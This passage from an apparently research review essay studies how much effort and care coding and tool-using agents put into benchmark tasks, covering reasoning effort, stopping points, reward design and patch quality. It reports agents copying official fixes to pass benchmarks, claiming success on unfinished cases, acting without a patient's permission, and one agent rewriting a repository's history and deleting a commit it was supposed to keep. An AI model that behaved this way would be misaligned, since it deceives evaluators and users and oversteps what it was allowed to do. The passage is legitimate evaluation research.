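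The lookups make it hard to say whether the agent worked less, because it can do more work by every usual measure and still submit none of its own solution. On one task, GPT-5.6-sol at xhigh first wrote its own fix, as it had done with reasoning off. It then found the official fix, replaced its own version with it, ran the official tests and confirmed that the copy matched. This took 27 model calls instead of 15 and cost about five times as much.

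Many of the lookups were also unnecessary. At xhigh, the agent read the fix on 33 tasks. It solved eight tasks only in the original environment and failed ten in both environments, so it must also have solved at least 15 of the 33 without the fix. An agent minimizing effort would have had little reason to look up a fix after writing one that worked, but the lookup makes more sense as a way of increasing its chance of passing.

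A programmer would be sensible to check whether someone had already solved a problem, and a fix that the project's maintainers accepted may be better than a new one. So looking up a fix isn't always careless, but it does spoil a benchmark meant to measure whether the agent can solve the problem itself.

The method of correcting the environment comes from Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a June 2026 post by the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Similar restrictions lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score on SWE-bench Pro by 14.1 points at maximum effort, but the older Opus 4.6's by less than one point. On another benchmark, Opus 4.8's score dropped by 5.2 points at low effort, about 4 at medium and high, and 9.1 at maximum. Jain also notes that the model tried to find the answer more often when it was instructed to keep working without stopping. The restrictions may also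 have lowered scores by blocking legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

### Thinking instead of acting

Reasoning and actions can replace each other. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna, a cheaper model in the same family, solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. These tasks were also 4.58 times as expensive with reasoning off, because the model reprocessed the growing record of its work at each call. Counting only reasoning tokens would miss this extra work.

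More reasoning can also come with more calls. On the original SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6-sol solved at every setting, it averaged 14.7 calls at low effort and 28.4 at xhigh. A little reasoning may reduce calls by replacing trial and error, while a lot may add calls for further checks and lookups. But the two comparisons involve different models, and the tasks are probably fairly easy, since the models solved them at every setting.

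Sun and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 label the agents' actions to see what the longer runs contained. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models checked their work more at the highest setting than at the lowest. They did so both on tasks they solved at both settings and on tasks they failed at both, so much of the checking did not change the outcome.

In some runs, the additional checks missed the problem. One task from another benchmark required an agent to clean up a repository. GLM-5.2 passed it at a lower effort setting. At maximum effort, it made more checks but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit it was supposed to preserve.

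### Continuing after the patch passes

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) found that coding agents usually keep working for some time after producing a good patch. If they did only enough to pass, they should stop soon after. The researchers saved the agent's patch after every step and later ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each version, without showing the agents the results.

The table gives medians for steps and for the share of each run. The last two columns cover all runs that produced a passing patch at some point, including those that later broke it.

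| Model and benchmark | Step of first passing patch | Steps after it | Share of run after it | First edit already passed | Ended with a failing patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Verified | 30 | 16 | 35% | 82% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, Multilingual | 34 | 18 | 37% | 66% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 38 | 57 | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Multilingual | 51 | 56 | 54% | 48% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Verified | 9 | 6 | 36% | 80% | 4% |

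Depending on the model and benchmark, the agents used 48% to 63% of their later steps for verification, such as running tests or writing new ones, and another 15% to 29% for exploring the code. Most of the models rarely edited the source again. Cim and colleagues found the same tendency to keep working in all five models they studied, and again when they tested one of them with a second scaffold.

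This is strong evidence that the agents don't stop as soon as they can pass, but weaker evidence that the extra work is wasteful. Work done after a patch passes can't improve its score, so by this measure it can only be useless or harmful. But the agent doesn't have the pass-fail result while it works, and the same checking may help when its first attempt is wrong. For Seed-OSS on SWE-bench Pro, the first edit failed in 62% of the runs that eventually produced a passing patch.

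In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) analysed what agents did after a moment they could recognise, when their own tests first passed. The study covered about 6,000 runs of eight open models. After that moment, its main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 more commands. These made up 42% of the cost of such runs with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, and 66% with SWE-agent, which adds a file viewer, an editor and a review before submission. With mini-SWE-agent, the agent submitted the patch it already had at that point in 80% to 87% of these runs.

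The same model worked more with the richer scaffold, averaging 93 steps instead of 51 and running its tests 12 to 16 times instead of 4 to 9. The review probably explains part of the difference, so the comparison can't show the effect of the better tools alone.

Yang and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if the agent had stopped once the same patch had passed the agent's own tests twice. With mini-SWE-agent, the agent changed its patch after that point in 10% of runs, and every 100 changes produced a net gain of about seven correct patches, so the extra work raised the chance of passing by about 0.7 percentage points. With SWE-agent, the agent changed its patch in 40% of runs, with a net gain of eight per 100 changes, or about 3.2 points. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired.

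These gains are small enough that even a modest penalty on effort could make stopping the better choice. In a further test on 386 new mini-SWE-agent runs, stopping after the second pass would have cut the cost by 23% and the solve rate by 1.0 point, though the true loss could be more than two points.

Reinforcement learning may encourage the extra checking. Pass-fail training made the agent in *SWE-Master* run tests more often. In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Baronio, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that their coding model overthought and checked its work too much after they greatly expanded its training. They noticed this while using the model but did not measure it, and they do not describe the model's reward. The model also learned to search with terminal commands instead of the tools its developers had supplied, because the commands let it finish tasks faster.

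### Ignoring a ready-made solution

Agents can even ignore a solution that would save them almost all the work. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in three benchmarks. In two of them, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In the third, AppWorld, where agents carry out everyday tasks through simulated apps, the help text listed a command that returned the solution.

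The agents made ten attempts at each task. The researchers recorded whether the solution, or the command for getting it, appeared in the output that the agent saw, and whether the agent then tried to read or run it. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b at high reasoning effort:

| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Tried to use it | Solved, nothing planted | Solved, solution planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
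| Terminal-Bench | 81.2% | 37.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 98.2% | 17.4% | 45.9% | 46.9% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% | 40.5% | 43.1% |

Other models showed the same gap. The agents did the work themselves instead of opening the file, and they often failed. An agent that cared only about its chance of passing, or about passing with the least effort, would have opened it.

Agents that saw the solution but didn't use it usually didn't seem to notice that it mattered, so ignoring it is no sign of diligence. Engländer and colleagues had another model classify the agents' reasoning in these runs. It found no case in which the agent suspected a trap, and at most 5% in which the agent preferred its own approach. In most of these runs, the agent's reasoning never mentioned the solution. Yet agents could use the solutions. When the instructions told gpt-oss-120b to run the solution file,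 it did so in 95% of attempts and solved 81.7% of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

The researchers also varied the agents' tools. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b normally had only a command line. Adding a dedicated file-editing tool raised the share of tasks with planted solutions that the model solved from 46.9% to 50.9%, but lowered the share of attempts in which it used those solutions from 17.4% to 11.3%. The same happened with a second model and a second scaffold. The researchers suspect that an agent with an editing tool goes straight to editing and examines its surroundings less. The better tool made these agents less likely to act on what they had found, which is different from checking their work less.

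GPT-5.6-sol searched for fixes while these agents ignored them, probably in part because the models differ. Jain also found a large difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Another likely explanation is that GPT-5.6-sol was looking for a fix it had reason to expect, while the other agents did not expect the planted solutions. Higher effort increased the use of available answers in both studies. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution in 11.1% of attempts at low effort and 37.1% at high effort.

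### Whether hidden tests explain the extra checking

An agent that can't see the hidden tests has reason to aim above the pass mark, as in the model of noisy exams, because a patch that looks finished can still fail. In about 30% of the runs that met Yang and colleagues' stopping rule, the patch failed the hidden tests. An agent's own tests can also predict poorly whether its code will pass the hidden ones. *FeatureArc* (2026) has agents develop software features in stages. On average, 52.9% of the final versions that passed the agent's own tests also passed the hidden tests for the new feature, compared with 47.9% of those that failed the agent's own tests.

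If an agent's own tests are this uninformative, repeating them barely raises its chance of passing. An agent with good reason to aim above the passing mark should look for a different kind of check. In most of the runs in *Done, But Still Working*, the agent instead ran more tests and then submitted the same patch.

The instructions explain only a little of why the agent keeps working after a test passes. The standard prompt told it to test edge cases before finishing. Replacing that step with an instruction to submit once the relevant tests passed reduced its cost by only 8.4%. When Yang and colleagues asked the agent at its first passing test whether to submit, it said yes in 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, its patch already passed the hidden tests.

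Another possible explanation is that the agent keeps checking out of a habit learned in training. Yang and colleagues trained the agent on 215 examples of stopping after its second passing test, along with examples of its ordinary behaviour. On new tasks, its cost fell by 30% on average, while its solve rate fell by 1.2 percentage points. This shows that training can easily change when the agent stops, but it doesn't show how the agent acquired the original habit.

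Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) ran the closest test of the hidden-mark explanation in *Building to the Test*. They varied whether agents could run the tests used to judge their work. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild a library of table components in another programming framework. Agents with access could see which of the 222 tests passed, but not their code.

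Without access to the hidden tests, the Claude agent took 92 to 177 turns and passed 165 to 189 of the 222 tests. With access, it took 212 to 968 turns and passed all of them in each of six runs. This increase in work is the opposite of what we would expect if hidden tests were the main cause of overwork. The agent had been stopping too early, and it used the tests to find what was still wrong. The turn totals don't separate the work it did before passing every test from any work it did afterwards.

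The Claude agent wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each run when it didn't have access to the supplied tests. When the agents had access, neither wrote any, even though some of the versions that passed lacked the reusable library that the task required. So although access to the tests increased the Claude agent's total work, it replaced the agent's own checks. But there were only 18 runs on a single task, and the instructions changed along with access to the tests.

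A better experiment would count only the work an agent does after its patch first passes. One group of agents could run the full set of tests and would know that passing them was enough. A second group would have the same tests but know that additional hidden tests would decide the result. A third would have only its own tests. If uncertainty about the result causes the extra checking, the first group should stop almost at once and the others should continue. If the first group also continues, habit is the more likely cause.

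Repeating the experiment with a better and a worse code-search tool would show whether better tools reduce extra checking, and whether they do so only when the mark is hidden. None of the studies of extra checking compared pass-fail with graded rewards, so they can't show whether pass-fail rewards cause it.

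## How good the work is once it passes

A pass rate can't show whether a better tool or a stronger model improves work that would have passed anyway, so *ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) scores agents' work on a scale. Its 107 operations research problems include scheduling surgeries and planning a network of cycle lanes. For each problem, the agent reads a brief and some data files, then writes a program that produces a plan.

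A plan that breaks a hard constraint scores 0. If a feasible plan costs $O$, the reference plan costs $R$ and no plan can cost less than $B$, the score is

$$q = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{R-O}{R-B}\right),$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. (Other formulas cover tasks without a useful bound.) Matching the reference scores 0.5. A plan passes if it scores more than 0.4, so it can be slightly worse than the reference.

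### Raising the pass mark

Li, Cai and colleagues recalculated the pass rates with stricter pass marks. Several agents had similar pass rates at a mark near 0.4, but as the mark rose, some agents' rates fell steeply while stronger agents' rates fell more gradually. If an agent passes 30 tasks at a mark of 0.4 and 12 at a mark of 0.5, then 18 of its 30 passing plans scored 0.5 or less, so they barely passed.

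The published averages also give a rough estimate of how far above the pass mark the passing plans scored. A feasible plan that fails scores between 0 and 0.4, so failures can contribute only a limited amount to an agent's total score, and the rest must come from plans that passed.

| Model | Feasible plans | Plans that passed | Average score, all tasks | Average score, passing plans (estimate) |
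|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57% | 35.5% | 0.32 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 34.6% | 0.31 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46% | 26.2% | 0.24 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43% | 27.1% | 0.22 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38% | 26.2% | 0.25 | 0.8 to 1.0 |

Passing plans scored well above the 0.4 mark on average for all five models. A group of them could still have scored just above the mark if others scored close to 1.

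Even a steep fall in the pass rate wouldn't show that an agent had chosen to stop at the 0.4 mark. The standard instructions didn't mention the mark, and the scoring program was hidden. The instructions told agents to make a plan feasible first and then improve it, within 45 minutes, and to let the optimisation software stop within 0.05% of the best possible result. On some tasks, a difference that small can separate a score of 0.5 from 1.

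An agent can also work hard on the wrong thing. On the cycle-lane task, Qwen3.6 Plus tried to make jobs and services easier to reach by repeatedly swapping projects in and out of its plan. But it had misread the accessibility formula, so its search improved the wrong number. Its plan was about 5% worse than the reference and scored 0.

### Changing the scaffold but not the model

The table can't show what better tools do, because it compares different models and the OpenAI models also ran in a different scaffold from the others. In *VERAS*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-5.4 and changed the scaffold. Their scaffold checks each plan against the task's requirements, has a separate agent look for violations those checks might miss, and then uses any remaining time to improve the plan. It rejects revisions that break more of the constraints it can check.

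They compared their results with the published ones for GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. The agent in that run had four general guides to optimisation, but Li, Cai and colleagues had also run it without them.

| Scaffold for GPT-5.4 | Feasible plans | Tasks passed, of 107 | Average score, all tasks | Average score, feasible plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with general guides | 57% | 38 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
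| Codex without guides | 57% | 42 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| VERAS | 67% | 46 | 0.39 | 0.59 |

VERAS mostly produced more feasible plans than Codex with the guides, rather than better ones. It passed four more tasks than Codex without the guides, with almost the same average score. The extra feasible plans may have been for harder tasks, which would lower VERAS's average for feasible plans. Even the gain in passes is uncertain, because Ma, Zhang and colleagues didn't match the amount of computing across systems and had used the benchmark while developing VERAS.

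Li, Cai and colleagues also tried guides written by experts, which turned eight failures into passes and twelve passes into failures. On the eight tasks that changed to passes, the agent ran about 13 more commands than without guides and worked three minutes longer. On the twelve that changed to failures, it ran about two more commands and took almost exactly as long. On the cycle-lane task, GPT-5.4 without guides ran the optimisation software for 257 seconds and found the best plan. With the expert guides, it limited that stage to about 60 seconds, switched to a rougher method and lost 18.6% of the accessibility. In this case, the agent did search less and do worse work when it had help, but there was only one run with the guides and one without.

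### Whether newer models write better patches

A newer model usually passes more tests, but its extra passes may come from different tasks, so comparing all its patches with all of an older model's can be misleading. In *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?*, Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2026) therefore compared patches for bugs that both models had fixed. They kept the scaffold the same and changed only the model. Of 300 bugs, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 133 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 108; both fixed 71. DeepSeek V3.2 fixed 133 and DeepSeek R1 fixed 79; both fixed 56.

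Two programs that look for security and maintenance problems found no significant difference between the older and newer models' patches for the shared bugs. The newer models' patches used slightly more memory, by 2% or less. Opus 4.6 changed a median of three lines, compared with six for Sonnet 4, but the newer DeepSeek model changed more lines than the older one.

This is weak evidence that quality did not change. One of the programs, CodeQL, gave identical results for 66 of the 71 pairs of Claude patches, so the test could not have reached significance even if the other five had all favoured the same model. CodeQL also rated 50.5% of the human fixes for these bugs as making the code worse, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' patches, so either the models write much better code than the projects' own developers or CodeQL is a poor measure of a good fix.

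### What maintainers think of patches that pass

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three software projects to review 296 patches by five AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they approved only 68% of the human ones. After allowing for this strictness, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

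Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and others were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them but falling short on code quality. The step to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality. So newer models did improve quality beyond what the tests require, but not at the same time as they raised the number of passes.

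METR found that pass rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than approval rates, but the difference is barely distinguishable from noise when only the leading model of each period is counted. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, so the rejections don't show that the agents couldn't do better or chose not to.

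Reviewers are harder on AI patches when they know the source. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 86.2% of respondents would accept a human's code clean-up without further explanation once it passed the automatic checks, but only 73.6% would accept an AI's. METR's reviewers didn't know the source, so this prejudice can't explain their rejections.

A maintainer's approval is also a pass-fail judgment, and it can be wrong. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,262 patches in which agents tried to make software faster, and re-ran 30 that maintainers had accepted. Eighteen delivered the improvement they promised, three delivered less, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Fourteen of the 30 changed what the software did on inputs that no test covered. Acceptance depended more on the agent's record with the project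 than on what the patch contained.

### Training on unit tests alone

These studies compared finished agents, so they can't show whether pass-fail training caused the poor quality. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, changed the reward and kept everything else about the task the same. They trained models to repair short programs with a bug in a single line. One reward depended only on the unit tests. The other was

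$$r = \tfrac23\,\text{pass} + \tfrac13\,F_1,$$

where pass is 1 or 0 and $F_1$ combines the share of bugs the model repaired with its precision, the share of its edited lines that the repair needed. For a patch that passes with precision $p$, $F_1$ is $2p/(1+p)$. Two passing patches with precision 1 and 0.3 therefore earn 1 and 0.82, so the model can still learn from a group of attempts that all pass, which a pass-fail reward doesn't allow.

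The table shows results for models with 4 and 27 billion parameters. For the last two columns, Zhan and colleagues asked the models to fix programs that had no bug.

| Model and reward | Passed | Precision | Lines edited | Left correct code alone | Broke correct code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, untrained | 36.5% | 35.8% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| 4B, unit tests | 55.1% | 30.0% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
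| 4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 64.9% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| 27B, untrained | 72.9% | 49.8% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| 27B, unit tests | 76.3% | 43.2% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| 27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 79.2% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |

The untrained models already made many needless edits, so Zhan and colleagues go too far in calling the unit-test reward the root cause. Training on unit tests lowered precision by about six points at both model sizes and made the models more likely to rewrite correct code. But the smaller model's edits became slightly shorter, and both models broke correct code less often. The comparison with PreciseCoder is more convincing because it shows that models could edit far more precisely without passing fewer tests, and that the unit-test reward did not reward them for learning to do so.

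The better reward also seems to have made the models more thorough. Given correct code, the nine-billion-parameter PreciseCoder model listed 27.6 possible bugs per 1,000 words of reasoning, compared with 10.8 for the model trained on unit tests. PreciseCoder left the code unchanged far more often when it had listed many possible bugs than when it had listed few. On SWE-bench Verified, it fixed 32.7% of the bugs, compared with 28.1% for the unit-test model, and its successful patches were closer in size to the human ones. The experiment didn't vary the models' tools, so it can't show whether better tools strengthen or weaken the reward's effect.

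### Other attempts to raise quality

In PreciseCoder, Zhan and colleagues could check which edits were necessary because they had a correct repair for every training bug. Most developers have to use a cruder check, such as a program that counts suspicious patterns in the code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to make AI-written code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 70 measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

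Kadam found that models often exploit a single automatic measure of quality. Some changed code in ways that satisfied the checking program but not human reviewers. Others, trained with reinforcement learning, wrote trivial code with little to criticise. A graded reward can therefore encourage low effort too, if writing less is an easy way to score well.

Kadam also re-tested some of the methods, and several of these tests did vary the scaffold by giving a model retrieved documents, a second agent to review its code, or repeated feedback from a checking program. For comparison, Kadam let the model write several versions and picked one using a ranking that relied heavily on the checking program. With the same number of model calls, this method matched or beat retrieval and the reviewer agent in most comparisons. The feedback reduced the number of problems the checking program reported, but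 an AI judge rated the resulting code lower for every model.

Kadam compared 66 published methods on one model, and 51 did better than a single attempt. Only one clearly beat picking from several attempts, about as many as would be expected by chance, and 22 did clearly worse. Much of the benefit that researchers had credited to better scaffolds may therefore have come from the extra attempts.

Among 13 current models, the more capable ones wrote more maintainable and more secure code, but not more efficient code. This doesn't contradict the study by Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, which had only two pairs of models and could have missed small improvements.

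### Agents that stop below the mark

Agents often stop before their work is good enough to pass. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested agents acting for simulated patients, for example by finding out which insurer would pay for a walker and then ordering it. Fourteen models made 1,974 attempts, of which 1,053 didn't achieve everything the patient needed. The agent declared the case finished in 744 of those and reached the limit of 150 actions in only 219.

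Vasudevan and colleagues say the agents couldn't find the route to the result. When they gave two models a working route, the share of runs that achieved everything without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. The models could do the work once they knew the steps. But a complete route also shows an agent when it is finished, and the agents normally had no list of the required results. Some may have stopped because they thought they were done. Of 717 final reports that clearly claimed success, 233 came from unfinished cases.

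Agents broke a rule in 28% of the runs where they achieved everything, most often by acting without the patient's permission. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, 81.6%, but broke a rule in 36% of them, while GPT-5.6 Terra completed 53.9% and broke a rule in 14% of those. Harder cases may explain part of the gap, since agents broke rules in 45% of the hard cases they completed and 11% of the easy ones. Agents don't seem to break rules to save effort, because the runs where they broke one took 80 steps on average and the others took 56.

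Apart from the supplied routes, these results compare models with the same tools. In another test, Vasudevan and colleagues made the cases easier by removing delays, deadlines and misleading contacts. Muse Spark 1.2 then completed slightly more cases (54.6%, up from 52.5%), but the share it completed without breaking a rule fell from 44.0% to 32.6%. This could mean that the agent became less careful when its work got easier, but Gemini 3.7 Flash completed fewer cases and also followed the rules less often, and Vasudevan and colleagues suggest that some obstacles had given the agents useful information.

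## How to detect lost diligence

The studies so far changed an agent's tools or its reward, but none changed both while measuring how carefully the agent worked. To find out whether pass-fail rewards make agents less careful when their tools improve, researchers would need to train at least four copies of the same model. Two copies would get a pass-fail reward and two would get a graded one. In each pair, one copy would have a weak tool and the other a strong one.

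### Training four copies of one model

Suppose the agents fix bugs and the tool searches code. The weak and strong versions of the tool should accept the same commands, because Xu and colleagues found that a different interface alone can change how many steps an agent takes. The experiment would then run as follows:

1. Write extra tests that go beyond what a patch needs to pass. Use half of them for the graded reward and keep the other half out of training, as a measure of hidden quality.
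2. Train the four copies on the same bugs with the same algorithm and limits. Repeat the training several times, because runs with identical settings can turn out differently.
3. Give every copy a new set of bugs, and make the search tool return a few false results.
4. Record each copy's steps, its checks, the share of false results it catches and how its patches do on the unused tests. Compare patches only on bugs that every copy fixed, since a strong tool also lets agents fix harder bugs.
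5. Swap the tools and repeat the last two steps, to separate habits learned in training from an immediate response to the tool.

The two rewards should differ only above the pass mark. If $q$ is the share of the extra tests that a patch passes, the graded reward could be

$$r_{\text{graded}} = \begin{cases} 1 + q & \text{if the patch passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A reward that also varied among failures could help for a reason unrelated to diligence, because a model learns little from a pass-fail reward when most of its attempts fail. *SEVA* (2026) reports that a model that checks whether sources support a claim typically earned nothing on five to seven of every eight attempts. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), coding agents earned rewards that also ranked their attempts among the failures or among the successes. Ranking only the failures raised average accuracy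 from 31.0% to 33.2%, while ranking only the successes raised it to 32.0%.

In that study, accuracy was 30.9% when random rewards replaced the ranking, no better than with the plain pass-fail reward. A similar control here would be to add copies that earn a random bonus for each passing patch. This would show whether agents respond to the reward for quality or just to any reward that varies.

These results are invented to show the calculation:

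| Reward | Tool | Bugs fixed | Steps | False results caught | Unused tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail | weak | 50% | 40 | 60% | 70% |
| Pass-fail | strong | 70% | 28 | 35% | 68% |
| Graded | weak | 48% | 42 | 62% | 74% |
| Graded | strong | 69% | 30 | 55% | 82% |

The figure that would implicate the pass mark is the interaction, which is how much more the strong tool changes diligence under one reward than under the other. If $D$ is the share of false results caught,

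$$\begin{aligned} I &= (D_{\text{pass-fail, strong}} - D_{\text{pass-fail, weak}}) - (D_{\text{graded, strong}} - D_{\text{graded, weak}}) \\ &= (35 - 60) - (55 - 62) = -18 \text{ points.} \end{aligned}$$

With the strong tool, both kinds of agent caught fewer false results, but the drop was 18 points larger under the pass-fail reward. The same calculation gives −10 points for the unused tests and 0 for steps. A researcher who counted only steps would find that both kinds of agent saved 12 steps and conclude that the reward made no difference.

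If the share caught had fallen by 25 points under both rewards, the strong tool would have made agents less diligent, but the pass mark wouldn't be the cause. That is the result to expect if agents check less simply because a better tool makes fewer mistakes.

The interaction is harder to measure than any of the four percentages used to calculate it, because it combines their errors. With 400 false results per copy, each percentage has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the interaction has a standard error of about 5 points. Variation between training runs adds further error, so one run of each kind would not be enough.

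### The closest experiments so far

No published study seems to have run this experiment. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*. They trained search agents with four methods on each of two versions of a Wikipedia collection. The original lacked documents needed for 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, and the second version added them. The methods divided credit among an agent's searches differently, but all four rewarded a final answer only if it was exactly right. For the combinations of method and collection, the researchers report accuracy but not how the agents searched.

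Training on the complete collection raised accuracy by two to six points, more than the choice of method did. Training on the incomplete collection also rewarded guessing. Under the simplest pass-fail method, the agent answered 1,697 of the 3,321 questions correctly at least once without the documents it needed. Other attempts at 866 of these questions failed, so training reinforced the correct answers, which probably came from memory. Training with a weak tool can therefore also lead an agent to answer without evidence.

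In a separate comparison, Zhao and colleagues found that agents averaged 1.6 searches with 47.2% accuracy under one method of dividing credit during training, and 3.0 searches with 49.1% accuracy under another. Because the method can change effort a great deal, an experiment on pass marks has to use the same one for every copy.

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) in effect ran the pass-fail half of the experiment in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They trained the same model with search engines of different quality and rewarded exactly correct answers. When the engine returned random passages, the agent soon stopped using it. With BM25, which matches words, the agent searched more and more as training went on. With a stronger engine that matches meaning, it settled on a moderate number of searches and averaged 43.0% accuracy, compared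 with 35.2% for BM25.

The agent trained with the better search engine searched less and answered more questions correctly, but Jin and colleagues didn't measure how well it checked what it found. They also tried different rewards, but didn't vary the reward and the search engine together.

### Counting checks and judging quality

Researchers can look for checks in the record of an agent's run. In their study of reasoning effort, Sun and colleagues counted how often an agent planned a check, ran a command to verify something or confirmed that a result matched what it expected. These counts measure diligence better than the number of steps does, but they include checks that could never have revealed a mistake.

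A judge of hidden quality needs information that the agent's tools didn't supply. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied an archive search tool that reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched, because it never returned more than 20. Jeffries gave three AI verifiers 30 false answers based on this and similar omissions. The verifiers accepted the answers all 90 times when the tool's output left out its limits, and rejected them all 90 times when the output stated those limits.

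In a further test, verifiers checked false answers that agents had written. With only the tool's output, they accepted 98%, even when asked whether the answers were correct. They rejected all of them once they also had the missing facts. A reviewer who reads only what the agent read may therefore approve its mistakes. These mistakes weren't necessarily careless, since the output gave the agents little reason for suspicion.

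### Errors planted in a tool's output

Giving an agent false tool results tests whether its checks catch errors, not just whether it checks. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what three tools returned to 14 models: a web search, a helper model that summarised documents and a program that ran code. In the code test, the models worked on 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers changed every number in the program's output by between 1% and 100%, and reversed the sign on half of the problems.

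Four GPT models solved between 85.2% and 93.6% of the problems without the tool. They still gave the altered result as their answer on 49.1% to 60.2% of the problems they could solve alone. The average for all 14 models was 33.5%, and Muse Glimmer had the lowest rate, at 4.7%.

Accepting a false result can be reasonable, though. Suppose an agent gets 90% of such problems right without its code runner, and the code runner is right 99.9% of the time. When the two disagree and one of them is right, the code runner is the right one about 99% of the time. An agent that trusts it is following the better evidence, and does badly in this test only because the researchers broke the tool.

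This doesn't excuse everything the agents did. When two Qwen models adopted an altered result, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning in 88% and 96% of cases, and the correct value in 73% and 64%. But across the search and code tests, agents warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained altered content. Most models also called the tool more often when its output was wrong, so they put in more effort without catching the mistake.

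How the false result reaches the agent also matters. Six of the models adopted altered numbers 40.2% of the time when the numbers came from their own tool calls, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. Although the two situations differed in other ways, such as access to the tool, a test of diligence with tools clearly should deliver its errors through the tool.

Yang and colleagues also trained three models on a mixture of correct and altered search results, with a reward for correct answers. Adoption of altered results fell from 83.1% to 80.6% in one model and rose by one to three percentage points in the other two. Rewarding correct answers did little to make these models more sceptical. The researchers didn't try a graded reward.

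The experiment compared working tools with broken ones, not weak tools with strong ones. To test whether a better tool makes an agent less watchful, researchers should plant the same errors, at the same low rate, in a weak and a strong version of the tool. If they plant too many, the strong tool will no longer be reliable, and the agent might notice and check more.

### Agents that can check but don't

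An agent that misses an error may have been unable to find it. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) separated ability from choice by requiring some agents to reconsider their answers and merely allowing others to. Two Claude models worked on 31 mathematics problems, and the table covers the runs in which the tool returned one false result.

| Policy | Correct, Haiku 4.5 | Correct, Sonnet 5 | Runs with a check |
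|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 72.4% | 81.5% | – |
| Must reconsider before submitting | 100% | 100% | 90.9% |
| May ask a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% | 68.5% |
| May test the result another way | 79.3% | 84.6% | 74.5% |

Agents that checked were right in 126 of 128 runs under the last three policies. Under the two optional policies, agents that didn't check were right in only 12 of 31 runs. The agents could usually find the error, but they didn't always look for it. They rarely used the available verifiers, calling the fresh copy in only 7 of 54 runs.

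The figures overstate how well checking works. The problems were easy enough to redo without a tool, and agents may have checked mainly when a result looked odd. The tool also gave a false result only once, so an agent could recover by repeating the call, without working out what had gone wrong. Under the compulsory policy, 11 of 55 agents repeated the same call and received the true value.

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. In its benchmark, ToxicBench, agents use tools to answer questions about small data tables, and the benchmark alters the tools' output but not the tables themselves. With the first relevant result altered, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 89% of 118 tasks in a single attempt. When it simply did each task twice and submitted the second answer, it completed all of them. When it was told to check the first answer during the second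 attempt, it completed 90%, or 97% with a checklist of things to look for.

The plain second attempt had no instructions to check anything, but later calls could return the true data. Tao and Yin controlled what the second attempt saw in a further test on 24 tasks. When it saw the true data, starting again gave the right answer 48 times out of 48, and reviewing the first attempt did so 47 times. Both methods failed every time if the key data was still altered.

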